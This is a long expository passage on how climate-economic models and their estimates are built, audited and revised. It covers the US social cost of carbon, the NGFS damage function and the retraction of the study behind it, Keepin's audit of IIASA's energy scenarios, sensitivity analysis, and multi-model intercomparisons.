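| 2010 | $26 (2007 dollars) | 3% | The world's | First common estimate |
| 2013 | $43 (2007 dollars) | 3% | The world's | New versions of the three models |
| 2019 | $7 or $1 (2016 dollars) | 3% or 7% | The United States' | Domestic damage only, higher rate added |
| 2021 | $51 (2020 dollars) | 3% | The world's | Return to the earlier method |
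| 2023 | $190 (2020 dollars) | 2% | The world's | New models and a lower rate |
| 2025 | None | – | – | Estimates withdrawn |

The increase in 2013 came from revisions to the three models, such as representing sea-level rise in more detail. The working group kept its discount rates and global scope. The modelling teams, not the government, made the revisions, which were not purely scientific because they included judgements about damage and adaptation.

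The fall in the estimate under the first Trump administration was a policy choice. In March 2017 the president disbanded the working group and told agencies to follow the White House budget office's general guidance of 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then used the same three models to produce interim figures, which appear in its 2019 analysis of a rule on power stations. Counting only damage within the United States reduced the value at a 3% discount rate to about a seventh of the previous estimate. Using a 7% rate instead reduced it further, from $7 to $1.

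The choices to count only domestic damage and to use a 7% discount rate did not depend on new evidence about the climate. The case for counting only domestic damage is that American agencies answer to Americans, who pay for the regulations. The case against it is that every country benefits when others cut emissions, so if each government ignores the harm it does abroad, all of them will cut too little. The 7% rate reflects the average pre-tax return on private investment. It suits a regulation that displaces such investment for a few years, but the 2003 guidance itself allowed lower rates for effects on future generations.

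In February 2021 the Biden administration's working group restored the earlier estimates and adjusted them for inflation, which gave $51, again without any change to the underlying models.

The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) changed the discount rate and replaced the older IAMs with separate modules for population and growth, climate, damage and discounting. Two of its three damage modules added up effects on particular sectors such as farming and health, and the third used a statistical summary of earlier studies. With a near-term discount rate of 2%, the three gave estimates of $190, $190 and $200, far closer together than those from DICE, PAGE and FUND in 2010. The agreement is encouraging, but all three used the same emissions, climate and discounting modules, so they were not independent estimates of the whole social cost.

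Based on the published figures, about a third of the rise from $51 to $190 came from changes in modelling and two-thirds from the lower discount rate. The 2021 document gives $76 at a discount rate of 2.5%, and the 2023 report gives $120 at a near-term rate of 2.5%. The $44 difference comes from the new modules. The other $95 comes from lowering the rate, first from 3% to 2.5% with the old models and then from 2.5% to 2% with the new ones. The split is approximate because the new rates vary with economic growth and the old ones were fixed. Some evidence also supported the lower rate, since market interest rates had fallen for decades.

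Research outside government also finds that the discount rate affects the social cost of carbon more than the damage function does. In *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, on a pathway where warming reaches 2°C, the social cost of carbon is $93 with a high discount rate and $1,200 with a low one, a factor of 13. Switching from the damage function in a 2017 study by Howard and Sterner to one from Nordhaus lowers the results by a factor of slightly more than 3.

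On 20 January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates in an executive order called *Unleashing American Energy*. The order criticised the calculation for "logical deficiencies" and a poor basis in empirical science. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a law plainly required it. Under this policy, most federal analyses contain no value for a tonne of carbon dioxide.

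The administration could cite real weaknesses in the estimates, including those Pindyck described. But uncertainty about damage does not mean the damage is zero, and none of the EPA's three modules supported a figure near zero. The practical effect is the one the court criticised in 2007, though that ruling concerned one agency's treatment of one rule and does not automatically apply to every federal analysis.

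### A new damage function for central banks

Bank supervisors usually use damage estimates in stress tests, rather than to judge whether a policy is worth its cost. In these tests, banks calculate how their loans and investments would perform in a difficult future. Many supervisors use climate scenarios published by the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors. The scenarios cover transition risk, meaning the economic effects of climate policy, and physical risk, meaning losses from climate change itself. Physical risk can be chronic, as when average temperatures rise, or acute, as when a flood destroys property.

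On 17 April 2024, *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change* by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They used economic data for regions within countries, about 20 per country on average, to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall affected growth in the following years. They projected that world income in the middle of the century would be 19% lower than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year, or six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C.

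NGFS adopted their function less than seven months later, on 5 November 2024, in Phase V, the fifth version of its long-term scenarios. The previous function used only average temperature. The new one added variation in temperature and several measures of rainfall, and it allowed a climate shock to affect output for up to ten years. According to NGFS (2024), estimated global losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of GDP to 7–15%, depending on the scenario. Most of the increase came from letting the effects of a shock persist.

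NGFS also switched to median settings for both warming and damage in Phase V, which partly offset the first change. Earlier versions had used more pessimistic settings because NGFS thought the old function was likely to underestimate losses. NGFS warned users that the Phase V estimates had a wide margin of uncertainty and left out tipping points, migration and long-term adaptation.

PIK, whose researchers produced the damage function, also helped to build the scenarios that used it. Wenz had co-written the study behind the previous NGFS function, and *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) lists PIK as a member of the academic consortium that works with NGFS on the scenarios. This does not show that anyone chose the function for the wrong reasons.

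### Uzbekistan and the missing uncertainty

On 6 August 2025, *Nature* published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang. According to the Daily Herald, they removed one country at a time from the data and repeated the calculation. Each removal changed the result only slightly until they took out Uzbekistan. The data showed the country's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000, and some of its regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. But in World Bank figures cited by the news agency Fergana, the country's growth stayed between −0.2% and 7.7% over 40 years.

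The cause was a mistake in converting currencies. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the switch between sources looked like an economic collapse.

The authors published a revised analysis on the day the critique appeared. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives their new figures, and The Daily Climate gives the critics' results with Uzbekistan excluded.

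| Result | Original study | Critics, without Uzbekistan | Authors' revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global loss by about 2050 | 19% | 6% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11% to 29% | – | 6% to 31% |
| Global loss by 2100 | 62% | 23% | – |
| Yearly loss in mid-century | $38 trillion | – | $32 trillion |

The critics' 6% and the authors' 17% come from different changes to the original analysis. The critics removed Uzbekistan and left the method alone. The authors corrected Uzbekistan's data, but they also changed the method by removing growth figures that combined two data sources and adding a term to control for economic trends unrelated to climate. PIK reports that leaving out Uzbekistan now has less effect, with the result staying within the main range of uncertainty. That is an improvement, but the range is wide enough to include the critics' much lower estimate.

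A week later, *Nature* published a separate critique, in its *Matters Arising* section, that did not depend on the Uzbekistan data. Schötz (2025) argued that the study greatly understated its uncertainty by treating regions of the same country as largely independent. If 20 regions were perfect copies of each other, they would provide no more information than one. Schötz found that the part of growth the model could not explain had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 1 would mean perfect copies.

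When Schötz allowed for this, average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth. Losses under high and low emissions became clearly distinguishable in 2049 in the original study, but not before 2100 in the corrected version. These data do not allow as precise an estimate of economic damage as the original study reported, but that does not mean climate change causes none.

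The revision allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, on the grounds that correlation was very low beyond that distance. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this did not resolve the problem, because regions in the same economic zone move together however far apart they are. The evidence favours Schötz. In the original model, regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart had an average correlation of 0.66, practically the same as for closer regions. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) finds a similar pattern between countries. Growth in EU members that do not share a border has an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.15 for neighbouring countries worldwide.

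### What NGFS told the users

NGFS posted a notice on 22 August 2025, 16 days after the first critique. NGFS told users that the study had received criticism and that the authors had revised it, in their view "with limited impacts on results", but that the revision had not yet been peer reviewed. The notice did not mention Uzbekistan, the critics' estimate of 6% or Schötz's finding that the results were not statistically significant. A bank that read only the notice could reasonably have concluded that it did not need to change anything.

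A fuller notice followed in November, at the front of the note by Ju and colleagues. It listed the affected outputs:

- all results from the version of the REMIND model in which climate damage feeds back into the economy;
- all "physical" and "combined" results from NiGEM, the model that NGFS uses to estimate effects on national economies;
- the separate GDP loss figures calculated with the new damage function, including those for individual countries.

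The short-term scenarios and results for transition risk alone were unaffected. So were the estimates of acute risk, which NGFS had carried over from Phase IV. A bank could keep Phase V results that covered only the effects of a carbon price, but could not rely on any that included chronic climate damage.

The authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* had decided that the changes went beyond a correction, and the authors planned to submit a new version for peer review. On the same day, NGFS (2025) announced the retraction to its users and, unlike in August, described both criticisms. It asked users to keep the retraction in mind when interpreting Phase V, but did not withdraw the affected figures or provide replacements. Users could go back to Phase IV, but NGFS had considered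 the damage function used there too narrow and likely to underestimate losses.

Some researchers think the original estimates may still prove roughly right. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that its own projections, made with different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude. That supports the view that losses could be large, but a stress test needs more precision, because the difference between a loss of 6% and one of 17% matters a great deal. The institute also describes a criticism published by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, that the study exaggerated damage by adding up delayed effects over many years without letting them fade. Banks have an interest in milder scenarios, but the length of the delay is a legitimate question, since NGFS attributed most of the increase in Phase V to persistence.

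### Finding the error and removing it

The critique of the Uzbek data appeared almost 16 months after the study and nine months after NGFS had adopted the study's damage function. *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (Pielke, 2025) says that *Nature* had known about serious flaws for more than 18 months before the retraction. If so, the journal knew about them before NGFS adopted the function. Pielke is a prominent critic of how climate researchers use scenarios, and this claim does not cover what NGFS knew.

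The authors posted corrected data and a new analysis the day the critique became public, and the retraction followed four months later. Other researchers could also adjust quickly. For example, *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* uses the same regional data set but replaces Uzbekistan's regional figures with national ones because of the critique.

The scenarios took much longer to change. NGFS updates them every two years, and in December 2025 it promised a new method for physical risk in the next version, Phase VI, due at the end of 2026. It also said that a new independent scientific advisory committee would advise on future versions, but did not say whether the committee could stop NGFS from adopting a study. NGFS's July strategy, *From Principles to Practice* (2026), still described better assessment of physical risk and stronger governance of the scenarios as plans.

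The NGFS list of publications up to 19 October 2026 did not include Phase VI, which had apparently still not come out by early December. PIK's *NGFS VI* gives 31 December as the end date of the modelling project, so NGFS could still meet its deadline. Even if it does, scenarios with a different damage function will have come out almost 17 months after the Uzbekistan critique was published.

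## What published code and documentation let outsiders find

Critics were able to find the Uzbekistan error because they could repeat the original calculation. Bill Keepin needed little more than a hand calculator to audit IIASA's study of the world's energy future. His *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983) found that the study's computer models had added very little to the figures the team put in. One of IIASA's modellers was still responding to the criticism nine years later.

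### IIASA's energy study

The study ran from 1973 to 1980 under Wolf Häfele, and IIASA published the final report, *Energy in a Finite World*, in 1981. The study took over 225 person-years and a research budget of about $6.5 million. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part. Many of them did not work on the part that Keepin criticised, a pair of scenarios for the world's energy supply from 1980 to 2030, one assuming high economic growth and the other low growth.

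IIASA divided the world into seven regions and described a loop of three models for each. MEDEE-2 converted assumptions about population, growth and lifestyles into energy demand. MESSAGE, the forerunner of today's IAM of that name, found the cheapest way to meet that demand. IMPACT calculated the investment, land and labour this supply would need, and its results were supposed to correct MEDEE-2's growth assumptions. According to the documentation, the team repeated the loop until the figures were consistent.

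The team said the scenarios were not predictions, but Häfele drew "robust" conclusions from them. One was that nuclear power would supply close to 23% of the world's energy in 2030, whether growth was high or low. Keepin calculated that this would require finishing a large nuclear power station every four to six days for 50 years.

### Rebuilding the outputs by hand

Keepin had come to IIASA in 1981 to study the models. He treated the loop as a closed box and tried to get as close as he could to its results from the inputs alone. His method had four steps:

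1. Take the demand for electricity and fuel from the study.
2. Rank the sources of supply by the costs that the modellers had assumed.
3. Use the cheapest source up to the modellers' limit on how fast people could extract or build it, then move to the next cheapest, until supply meets demand.
4. Plot the result against the published scenario.

For the region that included Western Europe and Japan, the inputs specified a stock of cheap oil and a maximum rate of extraction for each five-year period. He assumed extraction at the maximum rate until the cheap stock ran out in the early 2020s, then switched to the next category. The published figures for oil matched his curves almost exactly, as did those for coal, gas and uranium. For electricity in the high scenario, the match was exact until 2010. After that, coal declined more slowly in MESSAGE because the model included a penalty for leaving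 power stations idle.

He concluded that the supply projections were "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis". The loop was also less complete than it seemed, because the link from IMPACT back to MEDEE-2 existed only "in theory", as a passage in the final report acknowledged. A shortage of capital or land therefore could not change the scenarios.

The auditor took demand as given, so he did not test MEDEE-2, and he analysed only some of the regions in full. He also depended on a 570-page volume of documentation that IIASA published in 1982. Meadows, an earlier critic, had examined the models in 1981 without it.

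### How a small price difference decides the supply

MESSAGE used linear programming, a method that finds the lowest total cost when costs and limits are all simple multiples of the quantities. Such a program takes as much as it can from the cheapest source. Suppose that 100 units of electricity must come from conventional reactors (x) or from fast breeder reactors (y), which produce more nuclear fuel than they use:

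minimise 146x + 143y, where x + y = 100

These costs are from the study, for the years after 2005, in dollars per kilowatt supplied for a year. Breeders cost $143 and conventional reactors cost $146, so breeders supply all 100 units for $14,300. If the breeders' cost rises by 2.5%, to about $146.60, conventional reactors supply all 100 units instead, for $14,600. The total cost rises by about 2%, but the breeders' share falls from 100% to zero.

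With the original price restored and breeders limited to 30 units, the solver takes 30 units from breeders and 70 from conventional reactors. The modellers entered both the price that led the solver to use breeders first and the limit that determined how much breeders supplied.

In the study, conventional reactors initially cost $136, less than breeders. In the region with Western Europe and Japan, cheap uranium ran out in 2005, 25 years into the high scenario, and the cost of conventional reactors jumped to $146. Breeders were then $3, or about 2%, cheaper, and MESSAGE added them as fast as the limits allowed. The modellers had placed 1.6% of Latin America's uranium in the cheap category. Keepin calculated that with 8.7% in that category, breeders would never have appeared in the low scenario.

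In his most striking test, on the United States and Canada in the low scenario, he raised the cost of nuclear power by 16% and, by his account, the limit on coal mining by 7%. Nuclear power then disappeared from the electricity supply by 2030, and coal's share rose from 8% to 85%.

### The modellers' rebuttal

Häfele and Rogner (1984) replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios? A Rebuttal* that the critic had misunderstood what the models were for. The IIASA team had used them to keep a very large set of figures consistent while it explored several possible futures, not to predict, as physicists do, or to extend trends by a few years, as econometricians do.

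On this view, the outputs unsurprisingly resemble the inputs, because most of the work went into the inputs. For coal, experts had to estimate how much each country could mine, how much the exporters would sell and how much the ports could handle. Otherwise the model would have treated Australian coal as if it lay under Western Europe. Once the experts had finished, the calculation was straightforward ("There is nothing easier than a solved problem," they wrote), and anyone could repeat it.

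The team had also known all along that linear programs jump from one source to another, and they agreed that real energy systems mostly do not. They took the narrow range of workable solutions as evidence that the world had few ways to meet its energy needs. The breeders' small advantage also had a physical reason. Earlier work in the study had shown that uranium would last conventional reactors until 2020 or 2030 but not much longer, and the team did not want a scenario that made no sense after its final year.

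Häfele and Rogner's most damaging point was about the test for North America. The 7% was the increase in total coal mining over 50 years, but by 2030 the audit had raised the yearly limit by almost 40%, to slightly more than the amount mined in the high-growth scenario. When they put the stated changes into MESSAGE, which took about five minutes, nuclear power remained in the results.

| Share of electricity in the United States and Canada, 2030 | Breeder reactors | Conventional reactors | Coal |
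|---|---|---|---|
| Original low scenario | 47% | 30% | 8% |
| Häfele and Rogner's rerun | 6% | 19% | 60% |
| Keepin's calculation | 0% | 0% | 85% |

### What survives of the audit

The rebuttal shows that the changes described would not make nuclear power disappear, as had been claimed, but it also confirms the main point about sensitivity. In the modellers' own rerun, a 16% rise in nuclear costs and a slightly higher coal limit cut breeder reactor output by 88% and multiplied coal output by seven. A conclusion about nuclear power that depends so heavily on costs decades ahead is not robust.

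The finding that outputs nearly equalled inputs also still stands, because the modellers accepted it and disputed only its importance. Leo Schrattenholzer, who worked on the scenarios, explained its cause in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set* (1984). In the late 1970s many people doubted that supply could meet demand at all, so the team raised its supply limits and lowered its demand until the two just overlapped, "leaving very little room for optimization".

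It is a good defence that the real work lay in the inputs, and the criticism that they were arbitrary goes too far. But if the inputs determine the conclusions, readers need to see where they came from, and the final report gave little evidence for many of them and called some "guesstimates". The claim that nobody had said the loop was closed is weak because, although the final report was accurate on this, the volume of documentation stated that "the main model loop is closed with IMPACT".

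Some colleagues reacted to the audit by saying that everyone in the field already knew how little the models did. In *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies*, Brian Wynne (1983) found that what the study and outside experts had written about the models "flatly contradicts" this reaction. Wynne was an ally who had discussed the audit at length with its author, but his point holds because the audit measured the study against its own published claims about iteration and robustness, and readers outside the profession had only those claims to go on.

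Later events partly supported both sides. *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (Schrattenholzer, 1992) found that total energy use in the low scenario was close to actual use up to 1990, but that the scenario's nuclear figure for 2020 was at least three times the median of projections collected around 1992. Expert judgement had produced a reasonable total, but the scenario was weakest on nuclear power, where the audit had found the results most fragile.

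### Four kinds of transparency

People who call for transparent models can mean at least four different things, and the IIASA case shows why one does not guarantee another.

| Kind of transparency | What it lets an outsider do | What the 1983 audit had |
|---|---|---|
| Access to code and data | See what the modellers actually entered | Input files and printouts |
| Understandable documentation | Learn how the model is meant to work | The 570-page volume |
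| Ability to rerun | Change an input and get the new result | Hand calculations only |
| Ability to trace | Link a result to the assumption behind it | The step-by-step reconstruction |

In the files for South Asia and much of Africa, Keepin found cost reductions for coal power that the documentation did not mention. These reductions were apparently why breeders appeared in that region at all. Running MESSAGE would have exposed the mistake with the coal limit in minutes, but Keepin had his greatest success, in tracing results, without running the model.

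Current IAMs do best on access to code. In *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Skea, Shukla and colleagues (2021) reported that the teams behind GCAM, MESSAGE and REMIND, three of the best-known process-based IAMs, had published their code with training material. They also reported that open models usually come with a full set of reference inputs. But Robertson (2025) reports in *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that some members of the IAMC still don't publish their code.

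Models are better documented than the scenarios they produce. The IAMC runs a public wiki that describes how each model works. By February 2021 it had full entries for 15 models and short "reference cards" for the others. Robertson, who is otherwise a severe critic, considers model documentation generally sufficient but calls the documentation of individual scenarios grossly inadequate. The difference matters because one model can produce hundreds of scenarios, and its manual may explain what the discount rate does without giving the rate used in a particular scenario.

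An outsider can run an open model with its code and reference inputs, but reproducing a published scenario also requires the inputs for that scenario. Skea and colleagues describe the publication of input assumptions as patchy, partly because an IAM has far too many to fit in a journal article. IIASA warns that users of MESSAGE need knowledge of the field, research methods and scientific computing. The ability to rerun gets a partial grade because specialists can rerun some models but can't necessarily reproduce the results that governments read.

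Tracing is the weakest of the four. In *Transparency, trust, and integrated assessment models*, Robertson (2021) objected that the IPCC's scenario database left out critical input data and supporting documents, and so failed to make the results reproducible. For the sixth assessment report, the organisers asked teams to submit more, including the capital and operating costs of each technology and the demand for services such as floor space and passenger travel. If a team supplied the figure, a user can now check whether a scenario with little solar power also assumed expensive solar panels. In a later assessment, Robertson still found the information on scenarios inadequate.

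The two sides of this debate have different interests. Skea and colleagues include the two co-chairs of the IPCC's working group on mitigation, and Robertson complains that three of the four authors did not declare the roles they held at the IAMC. Robertson has been pressing the IPCC on this subject for years. The two sides agree that many input assumptions are hard to find, and they differ mainly over how much credit the improvements deserve.

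Some modellers would restrict access because people outside the field could misuse or misunderstand a model. Robertson rejects this as gatekeeping. The mistaken coal limit shows that the risk is real, but it also suggests that outsiders can limit the harm by publishing their calculations. The audit did this in full, so the modellers could find the mistake and publish a correction.

### Sensitivity analysis and sensitivity auditing

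Sensitivity analysis is the standard way to find out which of a model's inputs matter, since even a complete list of inputs doesn't show this. An analyst chooses a result, gives each uncertain input a plausible range, runs the model with many combinations of values and calculates how much of the variation in the result comes from each input.

The simplest version changes one input at a time, but it can miss the effects of combined changes. Suppose a region needs 100 more units of electricity. Nuclear power costs $136 a unit and coal costs $152, but the coal mines have no spare capacity. Raising the cost of nuclear power by 16%, to about $158, changes nothing, because the mines can't supply more coal. Opening new mines alone changes nothing either, because nuclear power is still cheaper. If both happen, all 100 units switch to coal, which testing each change separately would not show.

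A global sensitivity analysis varies the inputs together. For each input X, the analyst calculates the share of the variance in the result Y that X explains alone:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average result when X is fixed at one value and everything else varies. In the coal example, suppose each change is equally likely to happen or not, independently of the other. The four possible results are 0, 0, 0 and 100 units of coal power, with a variance of 1,875. The average is 0 when nuclear power is cheap and 50 when it is expensive. The variance of these two averages is 625, so the nuclear cost alone explains a third of the variation. New mines alone explain another third, and the remaining third comes from the combination.

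One of the main tests in the IIASA study doubled the cost of every source of electricity at once, and demand fell by only 8%. Doubling every cost leaves the order of the sources from cheapest to most expensive unchanged, so the test could not show how easily a different order would change the supply.

A sensitivity analysis takes the model and the question as given. In 2013, Andrea Saltelli, an Italian specialist in the method, and several colleagues proposed a broader procedure called sensitivity auditing. Its seven rules cover the whole process of producing and using a model's results. Most of them describe something the 1983 audit had already done.

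| Rule, in simplified form | What it brings up in the IIASA study |
|---|---|
| Check whether the mathematics is there to impress | A huge project lent authority to results that a hand calculator could reproduce |
| Look for unstated assumptions | Some cost reductions for coal power appeared only in the input files |
| Check whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty | Each technology had a single cost estimate for 50 years |
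| Find the sensitive assumptions before publishing | Tests in 1975 moved one technology's share from 0% to over 70%, but later reports did not cite them |
| Be transparent | Descriptions of the loop contradicted each other |
| Ask whether the model addresses the right problem | MESSAGE could limit pollution, but the team did not use those limits |
| Explore the assumptions together | The cost test left the order of the sources unchanged |

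This kind of audit produces no score, and its answers depend on the auditor's judgement. A determined opponent can find a questionable assumption in any model. Häfele and Rogner suspected Keepin of something similar, and thought the real dispute was between supporters of large power stations and supporters of "soft" energy such as small-scale solar power. Keepin said he took no side on energy policy. Others could check whether the curves matched, whatever his motives were. An auditor's motives matter more for rules such as the sixth, where auditors with different values may disagree about what the right problem is.

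### Who has time to check?

The *Scenarios* chapter observes that the assumptions behind scenarios often get lost as results pass from one user to the next. A ministry may take a figure from a report by a consultant who took it from an IPCC graph summarising a database. The code may be public, but nobody at the ministry knows which scenarios to look up or that the figure depends on a discount rate.

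Checking also takes a lot of time. Keepin gave up the work he had come to do, and his paper appeared about two years after he arrived. He worked in the same institute as the modellers, which few critics can do. Skea and colleagues note that modelling teams also have little capacity for documentation because their project funding is short-term, and that journals favour new findings over long descriptions of methods.

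Large models are also difficult to test thoroughly. In its second assessment report, quoted by Robertson, the IPCC warned that the size of such a model "renders full sensitivity analyses impossible". Testing every combination of just 20 inputs with two values each takes more than a million runs. At five minutes a run, the time MESSAGE needed for one region in 1984, one computer would take ten years. Analysts can learn a lot from a sample of the combinations, and computers are much faster now, but the models have also grown.

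Schrattenholzer concluded that a model should be "as small as possible" while still giving a reliable answer. The IIASA team had wanted models that one person could understand, yet each run of MESSAGE had about 1,600 variables for constraints and 2,600 for activities. A smaller model is easier to check but can answer fewer questions. For example, an outsider can read all the main equations of DICE in an afternoon, but a government can't use them to decide which power stations to build.

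## What comparing models can and cannot show

Few critics can spend two years on one model, as Keepin did. Model intercomparisons are a more common check. They have shown a great deal about how IAMs behave, but much less about which results to believe.

### How an intercomparison runs

A model intercomparison starts with a protocol, written rules that specify which scenarios each team will run. The teams use the same values for some inputs, usually population and economic growth, and leave the rest of each model as it is. They then run their models separately and report the results in a common format, and analysts examine how much the results differ.

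Even putting model results into a common format takes work. *Comparing energy system optimization models and integrated assessment models* covers eleven models. One represents Europe country by country and another divides it into two regions, so the researchers had to define three levels of shared regions before they could compare the results.

In early work of this kind, Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum compared how strongly different models responded to energy prices. The European Commission later funded a series of projects. AMPERE developed tests of model behaviour. According to IAMC's *Scientific Working Group on Evaluation and Diagnostics*, ADVANCE (2013–2016) set standards for documentation, and NAVIGATE (2019–2023) extended the AMPERE tests into a standard set of indicators.

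Harmonising an input removes one possible cause of the spread in results, which makes the remaining differences easier to explain. However, agreement on that input is then not evidence that it is accurate. If every team uses the same population projection, their results will match on population whether or not the projection is any good.

### The same carbon price for every model

Kriegler, Petermann and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic indicators for integrated assessment models of climate policy*, tested 11 global models with the same carbon taxes. Each team ran a baseline without climate policy and four scenarios with a worldwide tax. Two taxes stayed constant, at $50 and $200 a tonne. The other two started at $12.50 and $50 in 2010 and rose by 4% a year. The $200 tax went far beyond any real policy, but a strong, simple signal makes differences between models easy to see.

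The main indicator is the relative abatement index:

RAI = (baseline emissions − emissions with the tax) ÷ baseline emissions

If emissions in 2050 are 60 billion tonnes in the baseline and 15 billion with the tax, the index is 0.75. The index does not show how a model achieved the cut. One model could halve both the energy used per dollar of output and the carbon released per unit of energy. Another could reduce only the carbon per unit of energy, by 75%. A second indicator distinguishes these cases by dividing the remaining carbon intensity by the remaining energy intensity, which gives 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

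GCAM, IMAGE, MERGE-ETL, MESSAGE and REMIND projected large emission cuts, mostly through cleaner energy. AIM-Enduse, DNE21+, GEM-E3, IMACLIM and WITCH projected smaller ones, and POLES moved from the second group to the first over the century. The ranking of models by size of cut changed little between taxes or decades. Cuts also varied much less between regions within one model than between models.

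The experiment also helped explain the outliers. GCAM had very large negative emissions because a high carbon price shifted diets away from cattle, which freed land for BECCS. IMACLIM had the highest costs because its modellers assumed imperfect markets and people who cannot foresee future prices. *Overview of the EMF 32 Study on U.S. Carbon Tax Scenarios* found similar differences between American models. Under the same tax, more of the emissions cuts came from lower energy use in G-Cubed and from cleaner energy in NEMS.

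*Integrated assessment model diagnostics* (Harmsen, Kriegler and colleagues, 2021) proposed six indicators as a standard for the field and applied them to 17 IAMs, in older and newer versions.

| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Relative abatement index | Share of baseline emissions that disappears under the carbon price |
| Emission reduction type index | Balance between using less energy and supplying cleaner energy |
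| Inertia timescale | How quickly the model changes course when policy becomes stricter |
| Fossil fuel reduction | Fall in the use of coal, oil and gas |
| Transformation index | Total change in the shares of the different energy sources |
| Cost per abatement value | Cost of the policy, divided by the tonnes avoided times the carbon price |

Values often differed considerably between models. They also changed between versions of the same model, but in no consistent direction, so a user cannot assume that a newer version responds more strongly or at lower cost than the previous one.

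These indicators let a reader compare one model with the others. A study that uses only REMIND, for example, is likely to show large emission cuts for a given carbon price. But if all 17 models responded too weakly to a carbon price, comparing them would not reveal the error.

### Eight models on inequality

No scenario in the database for the IPCC's sixth report included a measure of economic inequality. Emmerling, Andreoni and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-model assessment of inequality and climate change*, addressed this gap with eight models of four types, all of which distinguish between income groups within a country. They focused on ten large countries. Their policy scenario had a carbon budget of 650 billion tonnes, a single global carbon price and no payments between countries. In one version governments returned the carbon revenue in a neutral way, and in the other they paid every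 citizen an equal share, known as a dividend.

The table gives the median change in the Gini index relative to a world without climate policy or climate damage. The index runs from 0 if everyone has the same income to 100 if one person has all the income.

| Scenario | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate damage, no policy | 0 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Climate policy, neutral use of revenue | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
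| Climate policy with equal dividend | −2.4 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

A government that consulted only one model could have been misled. In NICE, climate damage had no effect on inequality because its modellers assumed that everyone loses the same share of income. Dennig and colleagues had already shown with RICE how much depends on that assumption. In the models that represent the economy sector by sector, climate policy without a dividend increased inequality in 2100 by more than twice the median increase, and by up to 3.5 points in one of them, GEM-E3.

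For every result in the table, at least 70% of the models agreed on the direction of the change. This agreement is useful for the effect of climate damage, because the teams represented damage in different ways. It is less informative for the dividend, because equal payments reduce inequality almost by arithmetic. A payment of $500 is a larger share of a poor person's income than of a rich person's. The models add estimates of the size of the reduction, about 0.6 points for every $1,000 per person, and of how it shrinks as emissions fall and the revenue runs out.

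Most of the eight teams also took their baseline figures for inequality from the same set of projections. Emmerling and colleagues note that this made the results easier to compare. But if those projections are wrong about India, for instance, most of the models will be wrong in the same way.

### Counting independent models

When ten people measure a table separately, the average of their results is usually more accurate than one person's, because their mistakes partly cancel. If they all use the same faulty tape measure, averaging does not remove the error it causes. Statisticians can express the effect of such shared errors as an effective number of independent estimates.

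Suppose that N models each make an error with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

The average of n independent models would have a variance of σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be as informative as the N correlated ones:

n = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

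For ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, n is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6. Averaging them reduces the typical error by 20%, compared with 68% if they were independent. Adding more models hardly helps, since a hundred with the same correlation are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The formula holds for any estimates with correlated errors, including those from language models.

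The 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the correct figure for IAMs. To calculate ρ, researchers would need to compare each model's results with the actual outcome, but no one can observe world emissions in 2050 under a carbon price that governments have not introduced. Researchers also can't infer ρ from how similar the models' results are, because ten models that were all correct would also agree. The correlation probably also varies by subject, since models could share an error about the cost of solar panels but not about farming. *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (Sognnaes and Peters, 2025) says that research on how IAMs depend on each other is lacking.

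There are still good reasons to think that ρ is well above zero. Many models use the same storylines and least-cost method. Modellers also belong to the same professional networks, and Gusheva and colleagues found that a small number of men in Western Europe and the United States dominate the research. Agreement between teams can rule out some mistakes, as when three other teams reproduced the 2.6 pathway that became an RCP, but it cannot rule out a mistake in an assumption they all share.

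### Who supplies the IPCC's scenarios

Modelling teams voluntarily submit their published scenarios to the IPCC's collection, and a team with a large project and a fast model can supply hundreds. Researchers call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". Unlike a random sample, it is not drawn from a known population in which every member has a known chance of selection.

Teams submitted 2,304 global scenarios for the sixth report. Of these, 618 failed vetting and another 484 did not receive the climate assessment that sorts scenarios by warming, which left 1,202. Those came from only 13 of the more than 50 models that had supplied scenarios. Four models, REMIND, MESSAGE, IMAGE and WITCH, accounted for two-thirds of the 1,202 scenarios, and a single study accounted for almost half.

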